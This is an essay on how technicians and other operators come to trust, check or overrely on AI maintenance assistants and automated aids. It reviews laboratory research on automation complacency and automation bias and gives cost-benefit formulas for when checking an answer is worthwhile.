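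People who know less about AI may be keener to use it, as Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found across several studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. AI seemed more magical to people with low AI literacy than to others, though not more capable. This sense of magic was particularly evident when AI did something that appeared to need human qualities. Diagnosing a noise from a description might appear to need them, but looking up a torque value probably wouldn't.

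The link is less certain for the kind of AI that technicians use. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalyzed the one study by Tully and colleagues that asked 401 people which AI tools they had used. Lower literacy was clearly associated with having tried image generators, health apps and similar products. For text assistants, the link was small and could easily be chance (p = 0.39) after adjusting for age, income and a few other traits, but it was statistically significant (p = 0.01) with the original study's adjustments. Having tried a tool also doesn't show that a person would follow its wrong answers.

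In Fernandes and colleagues' experiment, people who knew more about AI judged their own performance less accurately. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' ratings of their own AI skills didn't predict how well they managed their use of a language model or how well they did on the task. Technicians' ratings of their own AI skills would therefore be a poor basis for deciding who can work unsupervised.

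General AI literacy may also be the wrong thing to measure. Knowing that the search can return the page for a neighboring model would have helped with the pump seal, but knowing how a neural network learns wouldn't have.

### Trade expertise

A technician who has been sprayed by a P-200B doesn't need to know anything about AI to distrust a procedure that leaves out the bleed step. AI literacy would at best tell him how much to worry about the answer, but he can use his trade expertise to judge the answer itself.

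Yamani and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which both task expertise and understanding of the AI predicted trust in it. We can't tell from this whether the experts' trust was better calibrated.

*Confiance et biais d'automatisation* (Marchand, Maille and colleagues, 2024) compared 37 student military pilots with 37 operational pilots and navigators. In a simulated ground attack, each man saw two satellite images of possible targets, one from a human controller on the ground and one from an AI drone, and had five seconds to choose. A label gave the reliability of each source as 20%, 50%, 70% or 90%.

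| Share of choices for the human's image | Students | Operational aircrew |
|---|---|---|
| Human labeled more reliable | 76% | 89% |
| Both labeled equally reliable | 60% | 71% |
| AI labeled more reliable | 37% | 28% |

Marchand and colleagues had expected the older, more experienced men to favor the AI when the labels were equal. The men favored the human instead, and somewhat more than the students did, although that difference between the groups could be chance (p = 0.08). When the labels differed, the experienced men chose the source with the higher label about 80% of the time, compared with about 70% for the students, a statistically significant difference. So they weren't simply prejudiced against AI.

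The experiment can't show whether expertise helps people catch errors, because the researchers deliberately made the two images equally plausible and left nothing for an expert to spot. The experienced men were also all older (29 to 46, against 20 to 28), so the effects of age and experience can't be separated. A maintenance version would need answers with real errors, and both technicians who had worked on the machine and technicians who hadn't.

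Expertise is narrower than a job title suggests. A technician with twenty years of experience on diesel engines may be a beginner with battery packs, yet may feel more confident working on them than their knowledge justifies.

### Losing trust and getting it back

Rejecting a right answer can be as deadly as following a wrong one. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as an airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

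People often give up on automation after seeing it fail. Inouzhe Valdes cites a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people abandoned algorithms after seeing them err, even when the algorithms did better than the human alternative. Marchand and colleagues describe a similar result from Merritt and colleagues (2015), in which people choosing between a human and an automated adviser at first favored the machine but shifted toward the human as they gained experience. We would expect both results if people began by thinking that machines rarely err.

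Statistically, one mistake should usually lower a person's trust in an assistant only a little. If one of 50 answers is wrong, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 9%, compared with 6% if none are. A technician who deletes the app over one such mistake has overreacted, unless the mistake reveals a whole class of errors. If he discovers that the assistant has no manual for the P-200B pump, he is right to distrust all its answers about that pump, but he has learned much less about its answers on conveyors.

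Lost trust is hard to repair because a technician who stops asking the assistant questions also stops seeing its right answers. In Lee and Moray's plant study, trust recovered as people kept running the system, but a technician who has put the tablet away doesn't get that experience. One easy way to rebuild trust is to ask the assistant about jobs the technician already knows well, where a right answer can restore some trust and a wrong one does no harm.

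### False alarms and silence

Predictive-maintenance software monitors sensor data and raises an alert when a part seems likely to fail. The title of Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* (2026) suggests that false alerts are a current problem in aviation. Repair companies are trying to balance accuracy against risk.

Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes two responses to a warning system. *Compliance* is acting when the alarm sounds. *Reliance*, in his narrower sense, is carrying on as normal because the alarm hasn't sounded. The two deserve different amounts of trust. In an invented example, two monitors each watch 1,000 bearings, of which 10 are failing.

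| | Sensitive monitor | Strict monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms on failing bearings | 9 | 5 |
| Alarms on healthy bearings | 99 | 1 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 8% | 83% |
| Failing bearings missed | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The sensitive monitor will annoy its crew, but it misses only one failing bearing in ten, so the absence of an alarm is useful evidence that a bearing is sound. Crews will think much better of the strict monitor, but if they skip regular inspections because it hasn't raised an alarm, they will miss half the failures.

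Alarms can be worth checking even when most of them are false. If a sensitive monitor raises 108 alarms and each takes ten minutes to check, a crew spends 18 hours finding nine failing bearings, or two hours per bearing. That is worthwhile if a failed bearing stops the line for a day. But a short-handed crew may not have 18 hours to spare, and will then leave alarms unchecked even though checking them would be worthwhile.

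In practice, people don't keep their trust in alarms separate from their trust in silence. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) found in *On the independence of compliance and reliance* that false alarms made people slower to act on alarms and also less willing to rely on silence. Misses seemed to affect only their reliance on silence. A crew annoyed by false alarms may therefore go back to checking everything by hand, even though a sensitive monitor rarely misses a fault.

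False alarms are difficult to count. A mechanic who replaces a bearing early and finds no visible damage can't be sure whether the alarm was false or just early. Boeing notes that the industry has no standards covering the whole life of a predictive-maintenance alert, and that the parties involved may want to optimize different things. For example, an airline may care most about avoiding delays, and a mechanic about avoiding wasted trips. Without an agreed count, a crew will probably judge the alarms by the last few it remembers.

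A technician may misread what a maintenance assistant leaves out. If its seal procedure doesn't warn about trapped pressure, he may assume there is none, even though the assistant may have just omitted the warning.

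## Why people check less when automation usually works

When an assistant is nearly always right, checking its answers seldom reveals an error, so people tend to check less over time. Researchers call it automation complacency when people check an automated system less than the risk warrants and miss its failures as a result. Most of the evidence comes from simulator studies in which people monitored gauges and radar screens, years before anyone asked a language model a maintenance question.

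### From incident reports to the laboratory

The term "complacency" comes from aviation. NASA opened a confidential reporting system for air crews in 1976, and its analysts used the word for crews who had wrongly assumed that all was well and stopped keeping watch. *Complacency*, a review of the term by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes a definition from a 1981 paper by Earl Wiener that lists even experience, training and knowledge among the causes.

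Aerossurance also describes a 2015 railway near miss close to Doncaster, England. A track team walked back from their work site with trains still running, and nothing happened. After lunch they walked back the same way, again without having the line blocked, and had a near miss. The whole team agreed that complacency played a part. No automation was involved, but the team had taken one uneventful walk as evidence that the next would be safe. A technician may similarly trust today's AI answers because last week's were good.

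Incident reports can't show how often people check less when automation usually works, because people don't file reports when a system they aren't watching works correctly. Early laboratory work was inconclusive. In 1989, Thackray and Touchstone had participants handle simulated air traffic for two hours with an automated aid that failed twice, and found no clear sign of complacency. But the participants had only one task, while pilots usually have several.

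### Three tasks at once

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 participants use a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. Participants had to keep a drifting marker on target with a joystick and pump fuel between tanks to maintain the right levels. An automated system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions, but it missed some, and participants had to catch those.

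For some participants, the monitor's reliability was constant, and it caught either 87.5% or 56.25% of malfunctions. For others, its reliability switched between these two levels every ten minutes.

People using an automated monitor with constant reliability caught 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 82% for people whose monitor's reliability kept changing. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes, so the constant-reliability group didn't start out careless. Some people in that group had a monitor that was consistently bad, so a high success rate can't fully explain the gap. In the other group, the periods when the monitor performed badly seem to have kept people checking the gauges.

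In a second experiment, people only had to watch the engine gauges. They caught about 97% of malfunctions, regardless of how reliable the monitor was. So the malfunctions were easy enough to see, but people missed them when they also had to steer a marker and pump fuel.

One weakness of the 1993 experiment is that its automation failed far more often than anything a manufacturer would sell. Even the more reliable version missed one malfunction in eight. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) therefore let the automation fail just once in a 30-minute session. People doing all three tasks were worse at catching that one failure than at catching engine malfunctions without automation. More of them caught it when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People who watched only the engine gauges did equally well early and late.

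In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and found complacency in both novices and experts. Simple practice did not overcome it. In one of the studies they cover, licensed pilots caught fewer engine malfunctions with an automatic alerting system than when they watched the engines themselves. In another, experienced air traffic controllers used an aid that predicts when two aircraft will come too close. The aid helped while it worked, but when it missed a conflict, fewer controllers noticed the conflict than when they had no aid.

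If people stop looking for problems because an assistant has been added as an extra safeguard, then when it misses one, they can be worse off than if they had no assistant. Whether the assistant is worth using overall depends on how rare its misses are and how serious the consequences are.

### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey explain complacency as a result of competition for attention. In the 1993 simulation, the marker drifted off target within seconds if nobody steered it, and the fuel levels also needed constant correction. The engine gauges usually needed no action because the automated monitor handled them. People therefore shifted their attention from the gauges to steering, where it had an immediate effect, and were not watching the gauges when the monitor missed a malfunction.

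This account fits the main results. People with no other task have nothing to draw their attention away, and they catch almost everything. When the monitor's reliability keeps changing, checking the gauges is useful often enough that people keep some attention on them. The controllers' eye movements also fit the account, because those who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less.

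A simpler explanation for the missed failures is that the gauges sat at the edge of the screen while the steering task sat in the middle. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, tested this by moving the automated task to the center of the display, but people still missed its failures. Other researchers laid the gauges directly over the steering display without solving the problem, so people can have a gauge in view and not take in what it shows.

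Showing a warning or a source link on the screen may not be enough to make a technician check a maintenance assistant's answer, because his attention is divided between the screen and the repair. He may see the line that gives the model number and not register that it is the wrong model.

### Is complacency just a label?

Some safety researchers think the concept of complacency is a mistake. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, use it as their main example of a "folk model", an everyday idea that passes for a scientific explanation. They object that such models replace one label with another, that nothing could prove them wrong, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant for.

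Suppose an accident investigator writes that a crew missed a failing gauge because they were complacent, but his only evidence of complacency is that they missed it. He would have called them vigilant if they had caught it. The word "complacent" therefore explains nothing, and using it distracts him from things he could have measured, such as how often the crew looked at the gauge and what else they had to do.

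British rail investigators seem to have run into this problem. According to Aerossurance, they identified "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of accidents and near misses among track workers since 2005, more than any other factor. Aerossurance wonders whether the phrase served as a convenient label. That suspicion seems fair, because nobody can work out what to change from a cause that fits three-quarters of cases.

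Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied to this criticism by defending three concepts: trust in automation, mental workload, and situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behavior, bodily signals and people's own ratings, and can distinguish them from performance. They also cited many experiments and rejected the claim that the concepts are unfalsifiable.

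The 1993 experiment is probably the better defense of complacency as an explanation. People who also had steering and fuel tasks caught 33% of malfunctions, while others without those tasks caught 97%, a difference that carelessness alone wouldn't explain. The experiment could also have disproved the researchers' idea, if reliability had made no difference to people with all three tasks. Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism is therefore much stronger against accident reports than against the laboratory work.

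Their recommendation that researchers pay less attention to inferred states of mind and more to what people do is still worth adopting. "He opened the cited page for 4 of his last 40 answers" describes a technician better than "he has become complacent", and it gives his supervisor a specific behavior to address. Gemma Innes-Jones, whose 2012 paper Aerossurance discusses, suggests asking whether the person failed to see the risk or saw it and accepted it. A technician who doesn't know that the assistant confuses pump variants needs to be told, but one who knows and skips the check because he has six more jobs before lunch needs a different kind of help.

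Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, have since extended this criticism to their whole field. They argue that it treats human variability as a defect, even though systems mostly work because people adapt to what designers didn't foresee. They also cite an irony that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Companies automate a job because a machine does it more reliably than a person, then ask that same person to make sure the machine is working. A plant is in almost the same position if it buys an AI assistant because its newer technicians don't know the machines, then relies on those technicians to catch the assistant's mistakes.

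### How much checking is enough?

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a different objection that is harder to answer. Someone who monitors several things can look at each only some of the time, and it makes sense to look least often at whatever fails least. They will miss some failures even if they divide their time perfectly. Suppose a warning light stays on for ten seconds, and a technician's other work lets him look at it every 20 seconds. He will miss half the warnings, and nobody in his place could do better. In a passage quoted by Aerossurance, Moray and Inagaki write that such behavior "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

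A missed failure doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, an investigator has to determine how much checking was appropriate and show that the person did less.

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency*, studied a flight simulation with one automated task. They assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention, found the one with the lowest penalty, and compared it with what people had done in an earlier experiment. They concluded that complacency didn't explain the poor results. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than people in the other conditions, which seems to support the complacency account, but their monitoring became more efficient over time, when complacency should have made it worse.

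Their model also implied that people should look equally often however reliable the automation is. That can't be a general rule, because if every look takes time or effort and the only benefit is catching a failure, people should look less often at a system that fails less often.

A technician with an answer on his screen faces a simpler choice than someone dividing attention among displays. He can make a particular check or skip it. The check is worth making when

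*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check reveals the error if there is one, *L* is the loss avoided by catching it, and *c* is the cost of the check.

Suppose 2% of answers to this kind of question are wrong, and looking up the procedure in the manual reveals 80% of the errors. The lookup takes six minutes, which at 50 euros an hour costs 5 euros. If a wrong answer would destroy a gearbox worth 20,000 euros, the check is worth 0.02 × 0.8 × 20,000 = 320 euros, 64 times what it costs. If the only risk is breaking a 50-euro plastic cover, the check is worth 0.80 euros, so the technician should skip it.

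By the same formula, checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above *c* ÷ (*d* × *L*). That threshold is 12.5% for the plastic cover and about 0.03%, or one wrong answer in 3,200, for the gearbox.

By the rule of three, a technician needs 23 right answers in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 12.5%. He might collect those in a month or two, but for the gearbox he would need about 9,600. Someone willing to act on a best guess could stop sooner, but hardly anyone will ask thousands of questions about one kind of job. Personal experience can therefore almost never justify no longer checking answers on expensive jobs, however accurate the assistant has been.

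The value of *d* depends on the check as well as the technician. In the invented pump-seal case, *d* was close to zero for opening the cited page and close to one for glancing at the casing gauge. A technician who opens every link may therefore still be badly protected against wrong answers.

The formula leaves out the possibility that a check will mislead the technician, who might reject a correct answer because an old manual contradicts it. If that happens often, checking has to catch more real errors to be worthwhile.

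### Who pays for the check and who pays for the mistake

The calculation above assumes that the same person bears both *c* and *L*, which is rarely true at work. The technician bears *c* with every check, in lost minutes, a missed target, or an awkward cover to refit. *L* occurs rarely and usually falls on someone else, such as the employer, the customer, or whoever is on shift when the gearbox fails.

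Suppose a ruined gearbox costs the employer 20,000 euros but costs the technician only an unpleasant conversation and some rework, which he would pay 200 euros to avoid. The check is then worth 0.02 × 0.8 × 200 = 3.20 euros to him. If he also bears the check's 5-euro cost, because he is judged on jobs finished per shift, it makes sense for him to skip it. Each skipped check costs the employer an average of 315 euros.

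*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a general model of this conflict between a worker and an institution. The worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to check the result, weighing success and failure against effort. The institution weighs these differently. In the paper's main illustration, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, which also counts only 30% of the worker's effort. The worker can therefore check less than the institution wants without misjudging anything, including how often the AI is wrong.

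The model also predicts that a slightly better ability to spot errors can abruptly switch a worker from doing a task himself to handing it to the AI and checking the result. Two technicians of nearly equal skill could therefore end up with very different habits. For some workers, a better AI makes the outcome worse for the institution, because they start handing over tasks that it would rather they did themselves. These results are mathematical, and Huang and colleagues assume workers who are more calculating than most real ones. Even so, the results give managers a reason to hesitate before treating unchecked answers as a problem of attitude.

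Injury is harder to weigh against the time saved by skipping a check. A company can put a figure on a gearbox and settle the accounts afterward if one department saves the six minutes and another loses the gearbox, but nobody can do that for a crushed hand. The injured person may be a colleague or a customer who had no say in skipping the check, and the minutes saved on a thousand other jobs don't compensate him.

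The formula is least reliable when a mistake could injure someone, even if we assign a value to injury. When *L* is enormous, the decision depends on whether *p* is one in ten thousand or one in ten million, and no technician can tell those apart from experience. Skilled trades mostly handle this with fixed rules. An electrician always confirms that a circuit is dead before touching it, without considering whether that particular circuit is worth the two minutes. Checking that the P-200B's casing gauge reads zero should also be a fixed rule. The formula is useful for the many checks that protect only equipment and time.

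### What happens as the assistant improves

If people check less as an assistant gets better, does the improvement still make the work safer? Suppose a technician checks a share *s* of answers, chosen without regard to which ones are wrong. The share of all answers that are wrong and slip through is then

error rate × (1 − *s* × *d*)

In this example, *d* is again 0.8. An early version of the assistant gets 10% of answers wrong, and the technician checks 60% of all its answers. A later version gets 1% wrong, and he checks 10% of all its answers.

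| Per 1,000 answers | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong answers caught | 48 | 0.8 |
| Wrong answers that slip through | 52 (5.2%) | 9.2 (0.92%) |
| Share of wrong answers caught | 48% | 8% |

Fewer than a fifth as many errors get through, so the technician and his employer are better off. But he now catches 8% of the errors instead of 48%. He finds a mistake about once every 1,250 answers instead of roughly once every 20, and many technicians take years to go through 1,250 answers. He gets almost no practice in recognizing bad answers and almost no reminder that they exist.

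The technician's safety also depends much more on the assistant staying accurate. If the vendor swaps the model or the manuals go out of date, the error rate could return to 10% while he still checks only one answer in ten. Out of every 1,000 answers, he would then miss 92 wrong ones, compared with 52 when he knew the error rate was 10%.

A check that costs 5 euros is worth making if a wrong answer would lose more than 62.50 euros when 10% of answers are wrong, or more than 625 euros when 1% are. When the assistant improves from the first error rate to the second, only jobs with potential losses between those two figures stop needing a check. Jobs with more at stake still need one, and jobs with less at stake never did. The technician's cut in checking may be about right if the tenth of answers he still checks are the ones about gearboxes, but not if they are just the ones he gets on quiet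 afternoons.

Many checks aren't a matter of yes or no, because a technician can read one page or spend half an hour cross-checking. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out the best amount of time for this case. The model assumes that steady searching finds an error after *k* minutes on average, and that the chance of not having found it yet shrinks exponentially. Measure *L* in minutes of work as well. Checking pays only if the error rate *p* is above *k* ÷ *L*, and the best checking time is then

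*k* × ln(*p* ÷ (*k* ÷ *L*))

In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average and repairing it takes ten, while a missed one costs ten hours. *L* is therefore 590 minutes and the threshold is about 0.85%. The formula gives these results:

| Error rate | Best checking time | Errors that slip through | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 min | 0.85% | 92% |
| 5% | 8.9 min | 0.85% | 83% |
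| 2% | 4.3 min | 0.85% | 58% |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 0.85% | 15% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% | 0% |

The third column shows that improving the assistant doesn't reduce the errors that get through until it is good enough to leave unchecked, because an ideal checker uses the improvement to save time. The last column is relevant to Moray and Inagaki's point. Even the ideal checker goes from catching 92% of errors to catching 15% as the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, so a steep fall in the share caught doesn't prove complacency. Compared with the ideal checker, the technician in the earlier example checked far too little with the bad version of the assistant, when 5.2% of answers were uncaught errors, and was close to ideal with the good version, when 0.92% were.

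That conclusion depends on the assumptions. Lijo reports that the rate in the third column is no longer constant if detection follows a different curve. Whatever the curve, people who overestimate an assistant will never spend more time checking than they should, and will never let fewer errors through than if they had judged it accurately.

With the numbers above and a true error rate above 8.5%, someone who believes the rate is a tenth of its true value spends about 12 fewer minutes on each task. But when the time lost to the extra errors is included, no matter who loses it, each task takes 33.5 minutes more in total. Someone who is ten times too suspicious loses only about seven minutes per task. So a technician who doesn't know how good an assistant is should lean toward distrust, at least where ten hours of work are at stake.

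Lijo tested the prediction about overtrust on AI reviewers, which checked AI-written business briefs for wrong figures. When reviewers were told that the writer's error rate was a tenth of its true rate, they checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief than when they knew the true rate. They let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when they knew the true rate. People might adjust their checking less closely to a stated error rate, and few technicians are ever given one.

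### From gauges to written advice

A technician reading an answer differs from a pilot watching gauges in ways that cut both ways.

A technician who asks for an answer is looking at it when the error appears. This gives him an advantage over participants in the 1993 study, who missed malfunctions largely because they were busy with other tasks. But those malfunctions were obvious to anyone watching, so people with no other task caught 97% of them. A wrong torque value looks just like a right one, and the technician can't detect it by studying the screen. He has to leave the repair to check the manual or the machine's plate. The attention explanation probably applies fully to that check, because the unfinished repair is the competing task.

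The benefit of varying reliability may not carry over either. The simulated monitor performed poorly for ten minutes at a time, long enough for people to notice. An assistant's errors are more likely to cluster by machine than by time. A technician may never see that the wrong answers are all about one old compressor if they are scattered among good answers about other machines.

The timescales are also very different. In the laboratory, detection fell behind within 20 minutes of continuous watching. A technician may ask four questions a day for a year, with hours of other work between them, and the gauge experiments don't show how fast his checking will decline or whether it will level off. Also, a technician who follows a bad answer takes a harmful action, whereas someone who misses a malfunction fails to act. Researchers have studied such harmful actions separately, as commission errors.

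The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a newer randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with the help of suggestions marked as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, as the checking formula would predict for a higher *c*. People with a more favorable attitude to AI also corrected fewer errors. However, labeling data is very different from rebuilding a pump, and the participants didn't risk damaging equipment or injuring themselves. The extra effort in the experiment was also in making the correction, while most of a technician's effort goes into finding out whether an answer is wrong.

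## Why people follow a wrong recommendation

Complacency explains omission errors, in which people fail to act because an automated aid gave no warning. For example, a technician might let a bearing run until it seizes because the monitor never raised an alert. A maintenance assistant more often does harm through commission errors, in which people do something wrong because the aid recommended it, such as replacing a healthy pump.

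Both errors can come from automation bias, which is relying on an automated recommendation instead of looking for and weighing information oneself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, describes harms to users and bystanders that range from false legal accusations to death.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review gives three likely causes. One is saving effort, since accepting an answer takes far less thought than working out why a pump has lost pressure. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), people often choose to rely on flawed automation to keep their attention for other tasks.

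People may also assume that the machine has better information than they do, or analyzes it better, and so believe its recommendation even when a gauge reading contradicts it.

The remaining cause is shared responsibility. People often put in less effort in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. Someone working with an aid may likewise check less because they treat it as a colleague who is already watching the gauges.

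Making checks quicker should help if technicians follow wrong recommendations to save effort. It won't do much if they see a gauge that contradicts the AI and believe the AI anyway, so an employer would want to know which cause is at work.

### Pilots and the wrong engine

Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, had flight crews in a simulator decide which of two engines was more badly damaged and shut it down. Some crews used a paper checklist. Others used an electronic one that itself reported the state of the aircraft and recommended shutting down the wrong engine. Of the pilots with the electronic checklist, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with paper.

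The 25% shows that pilots could pick the wrong engine without any bad advice, so the electronic checklist can account for at most the other 50 percentage points. Mosier and colleagues also found signs that working from memory discouraged crews from gathering information, much as the electronic checklist did. The problem may therefore be less with computers than with any shortcut that lets a crew act without checking the engine.

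In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots who flew aircraft with computerized cockpits. During a simulated flight, a fire warning came on for an engine that wasn't on fire, and every pilot shut the engine down.

The decision to shut down is easy to defend, because an unnecessary shutdown usually does far less harm than ignoring a real fire. But 67% of the pilots later remembered confirming signs of fire that had not been there, which is harder to explain. A follow-up with two-person crews found the same kind of false memory.

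A technician could therefore write "gauge checked, pressure normal" on a work order in good faith without having taken in the reading. If an investigator asks him a week later what the gauge showed, he may give the reading that the assistant's diagnosis implied.

### Accurate gauges in plain view

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students who weren't pilots. Their main job was to keep a drifting target centered with a joystick. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

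Skitka told the students who had the aid that it could be wrong but that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it didn't announce, while students without it missed 3% of them. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%. Only one student followed none, and almost a quarter followed all six. The aid still raised the average number of correct responses from about 84 to 89 out of 100, because it was usually right.

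On average, these students guessed that the aid's instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed most of its mistakes. A technician who says "I don't really trust that thing" may be just as likely to follow a wrong answer if he doesn't look at the gauge.

Students who made more commission errors tended to say that the aid made them more accurate and that it let them off-load responsibility for the gauges (both correlations were roughly 0.6). This fits the idea of shared responsibility, but the students answered the questions after the task. A student who had just spent an hour following the aid's recommendations might describe it as responsible for the gauges, whatever his reason for following them.

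Skitka's next experiment tested shared responsibility more directly, with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. The pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the students working alone. Social loafing could explain this, but so could the multiplication problems Skitka gave the second person to solve while monitoring. Printing the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no difference either.

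Mosier and colleagues report that pilots in the 1998 study who felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. But when the researchers tried to create that feeling in the experiment, performance didn't change significantly. Perhaps careful pilots feel accountable, but telling less careful pilots that they are accountable doesn't make them careful.

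### Do people overrule the gauge or never look at it?

Skitka also tested whether people trust a computer over gauges when they can see both. She had 70 students read about an aircraft whose computer reported that engine 1 was on fire while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. The students then chose between the computer and the gauges 18 times. Each time, Skitka told them how reliable both were and whether an airport was nearby.

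The students showed no overall preference for the computer. They mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, and when the two were equal they split about evenly. A second version, about a car with an engine warning, gave the same average result with 69 other students. Some students consistently leaned toward the computer, but others leaned toward the gauges.

Skitka concluded that people commit these errors mainly because they fail to check other information, not because they see it and discount it. This is evidence against authority as the main cause, at least in its simplest form. However, the students read in the scenario that the two sources disagreed. In a plant, somebody has to notice the disagreement, which is the hardest part of the job.

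### AutoCAMS, a plant with a diagnostic aid

The laboratory task closest to a technician's fault-finding is AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a life-support plant in a space capsule. The plant controls oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity automatically until a valve leaks, blocks or sticks open, or a sensor fails. An alarm then comes on, and the user has to identify the fault and order the right repair. The repair takes a minute, during which the user keeps the affected system in range by hand. If the repair was wrong, the alarm stays on.

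An aid can name the fault as soon as the alarm sounds. To check the diagnosis, the user clicks on a tank, a flow meter or a history graph, and the reading appears for ten seconds. Because every reading stays hidden until somebody clicks on it, the computer has a full record of what each person looked at before acting. That record gives the verification score:

Verification score = needed readings opened before ordering a repair ÷ readings needed to confirm the diagnosis

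Most faults take two to four readings to diagnose. If a diagnosis needs four readings and the user opens three of them, the score is 75%, no matter how many irrelevant graphs the user also opens. For the hardest faults, the score also counts two interventions the user makes in the plant to tell apart two faults that otherwise look the same.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students on AutoCAMS for half a day and tested them on another day. One group had no aid. The other three had aids that gave identical diagnoses but did different amounts of the remaining work. The researchers told these three groups that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

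After 18 correct diagnoses in the experiment, the aid gave a wrong one.

| Aid | People in group | Wrong diagnosis of that fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 1 |
| Names the fault | 14 | 6 |
| Names the fault and lists the actions | 14 | 7 |
| Names the fault, lists the actions and carries them out once approved | 14 | 5 |

Eighteen of the 42 people with an aid (43%) accepted the wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 people without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault, so the fault wasn't especially hard to diagnose. In earlier AutoCAMS experiments by Bahner and colleagues, the share who accepted a wrong diagnosis ranged from 21% to 75%.

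The aid was still worth having on average. People using it identified about 100% of the faults that it diagnosed correctly, while the group without one identified 91% over the same period. If the aid is wrong with probability *e* and 43% of people follow it when it is, the share of faults they identify is

1 − 0.43 × *e*

This stays above 91% until *e* reaches about 21%. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites a similar limit from work by Wickens and Dixon: an aid that is right less than 70% to 75% of the time may leave people worse off than no aid. Both limits give every wrong diagnosis the same weight, which is reasonable for a simulated valve but not for a pump full of hot liquid.

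The students hadn't stopped checking the aid, either. While it was right, their average verification score was 93.5%. Over time they sensibly saved effort by opening fewer of the readings that were merely useful, while still opening nearly all the necessary ones. The score was 97.6% for the faults that were easiest to verify and 91.1% for the hardest. On the hardest faults, the students whose aid carried out the repair itself checked the least. They usually opened the readings but left out the interventions.

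### Looking without seeing

Seven of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had skipped at least one reading they needed to check. The other 11 had opened every necessary reading, and those readings plainly contradicted the aid's diagnosis. All the students had passed a test on identifying the faults.

To explain why some people missed the aid's mistake, Manzey and colleagues compared how long people spent on each reading. While the aid was right, those who later caught its mistake took about as long as those who missed it. When the aid was wrong, the people who caught the mistake spent much longer on each reading, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace, as if the numbers were what they expected.

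The researchers call this "looking-but-not-seeing". The person carries out the check and looks at the number, but doesn't pay enough attention to notice that it is surprising. Timing alone can't prove this, because someone who noticed the contradiction and instantly dismissed it would also have kept up the usual pace.

The researchers ran a second experiment, with 88 other students, to tell these two possibilities apart. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis. The researchers then asked the student what the aid had diagnosed, which readings the student had opened, and how those readings related to each other.

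| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People who faced the wrong diagnosis | 42 | 88 |
| Accepted it | 18 | 11 |
| Of these, skipped a needed check | 7 | 6 |
| Of these, made every needed check | 11 | 5 |

Five people in the second experiment made every needed check and still followed the wrong recommendation. Four of them couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, but it was much too low. Only one person knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he couldn't give a clear reason. Of the 77 people who caught the mistake, only four failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

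The three false reports of nitrogen flow closely resemble the pilots' memories of a fire, because in both cases people reported evidence that would have fitted the recommendation. The numbers are tiny, but the AutoCAMS click records, unlike the pilots' memories, can show that these students did open the reading they misreported.

Across the two experiments, 13 people skipped a needed check and 16 made every needed check, so a log would have made roughly half of these errors look like diligent work. Similarly, a record that a technician opened the cited page shows that it was on his screen, but not that he paid attention to it.

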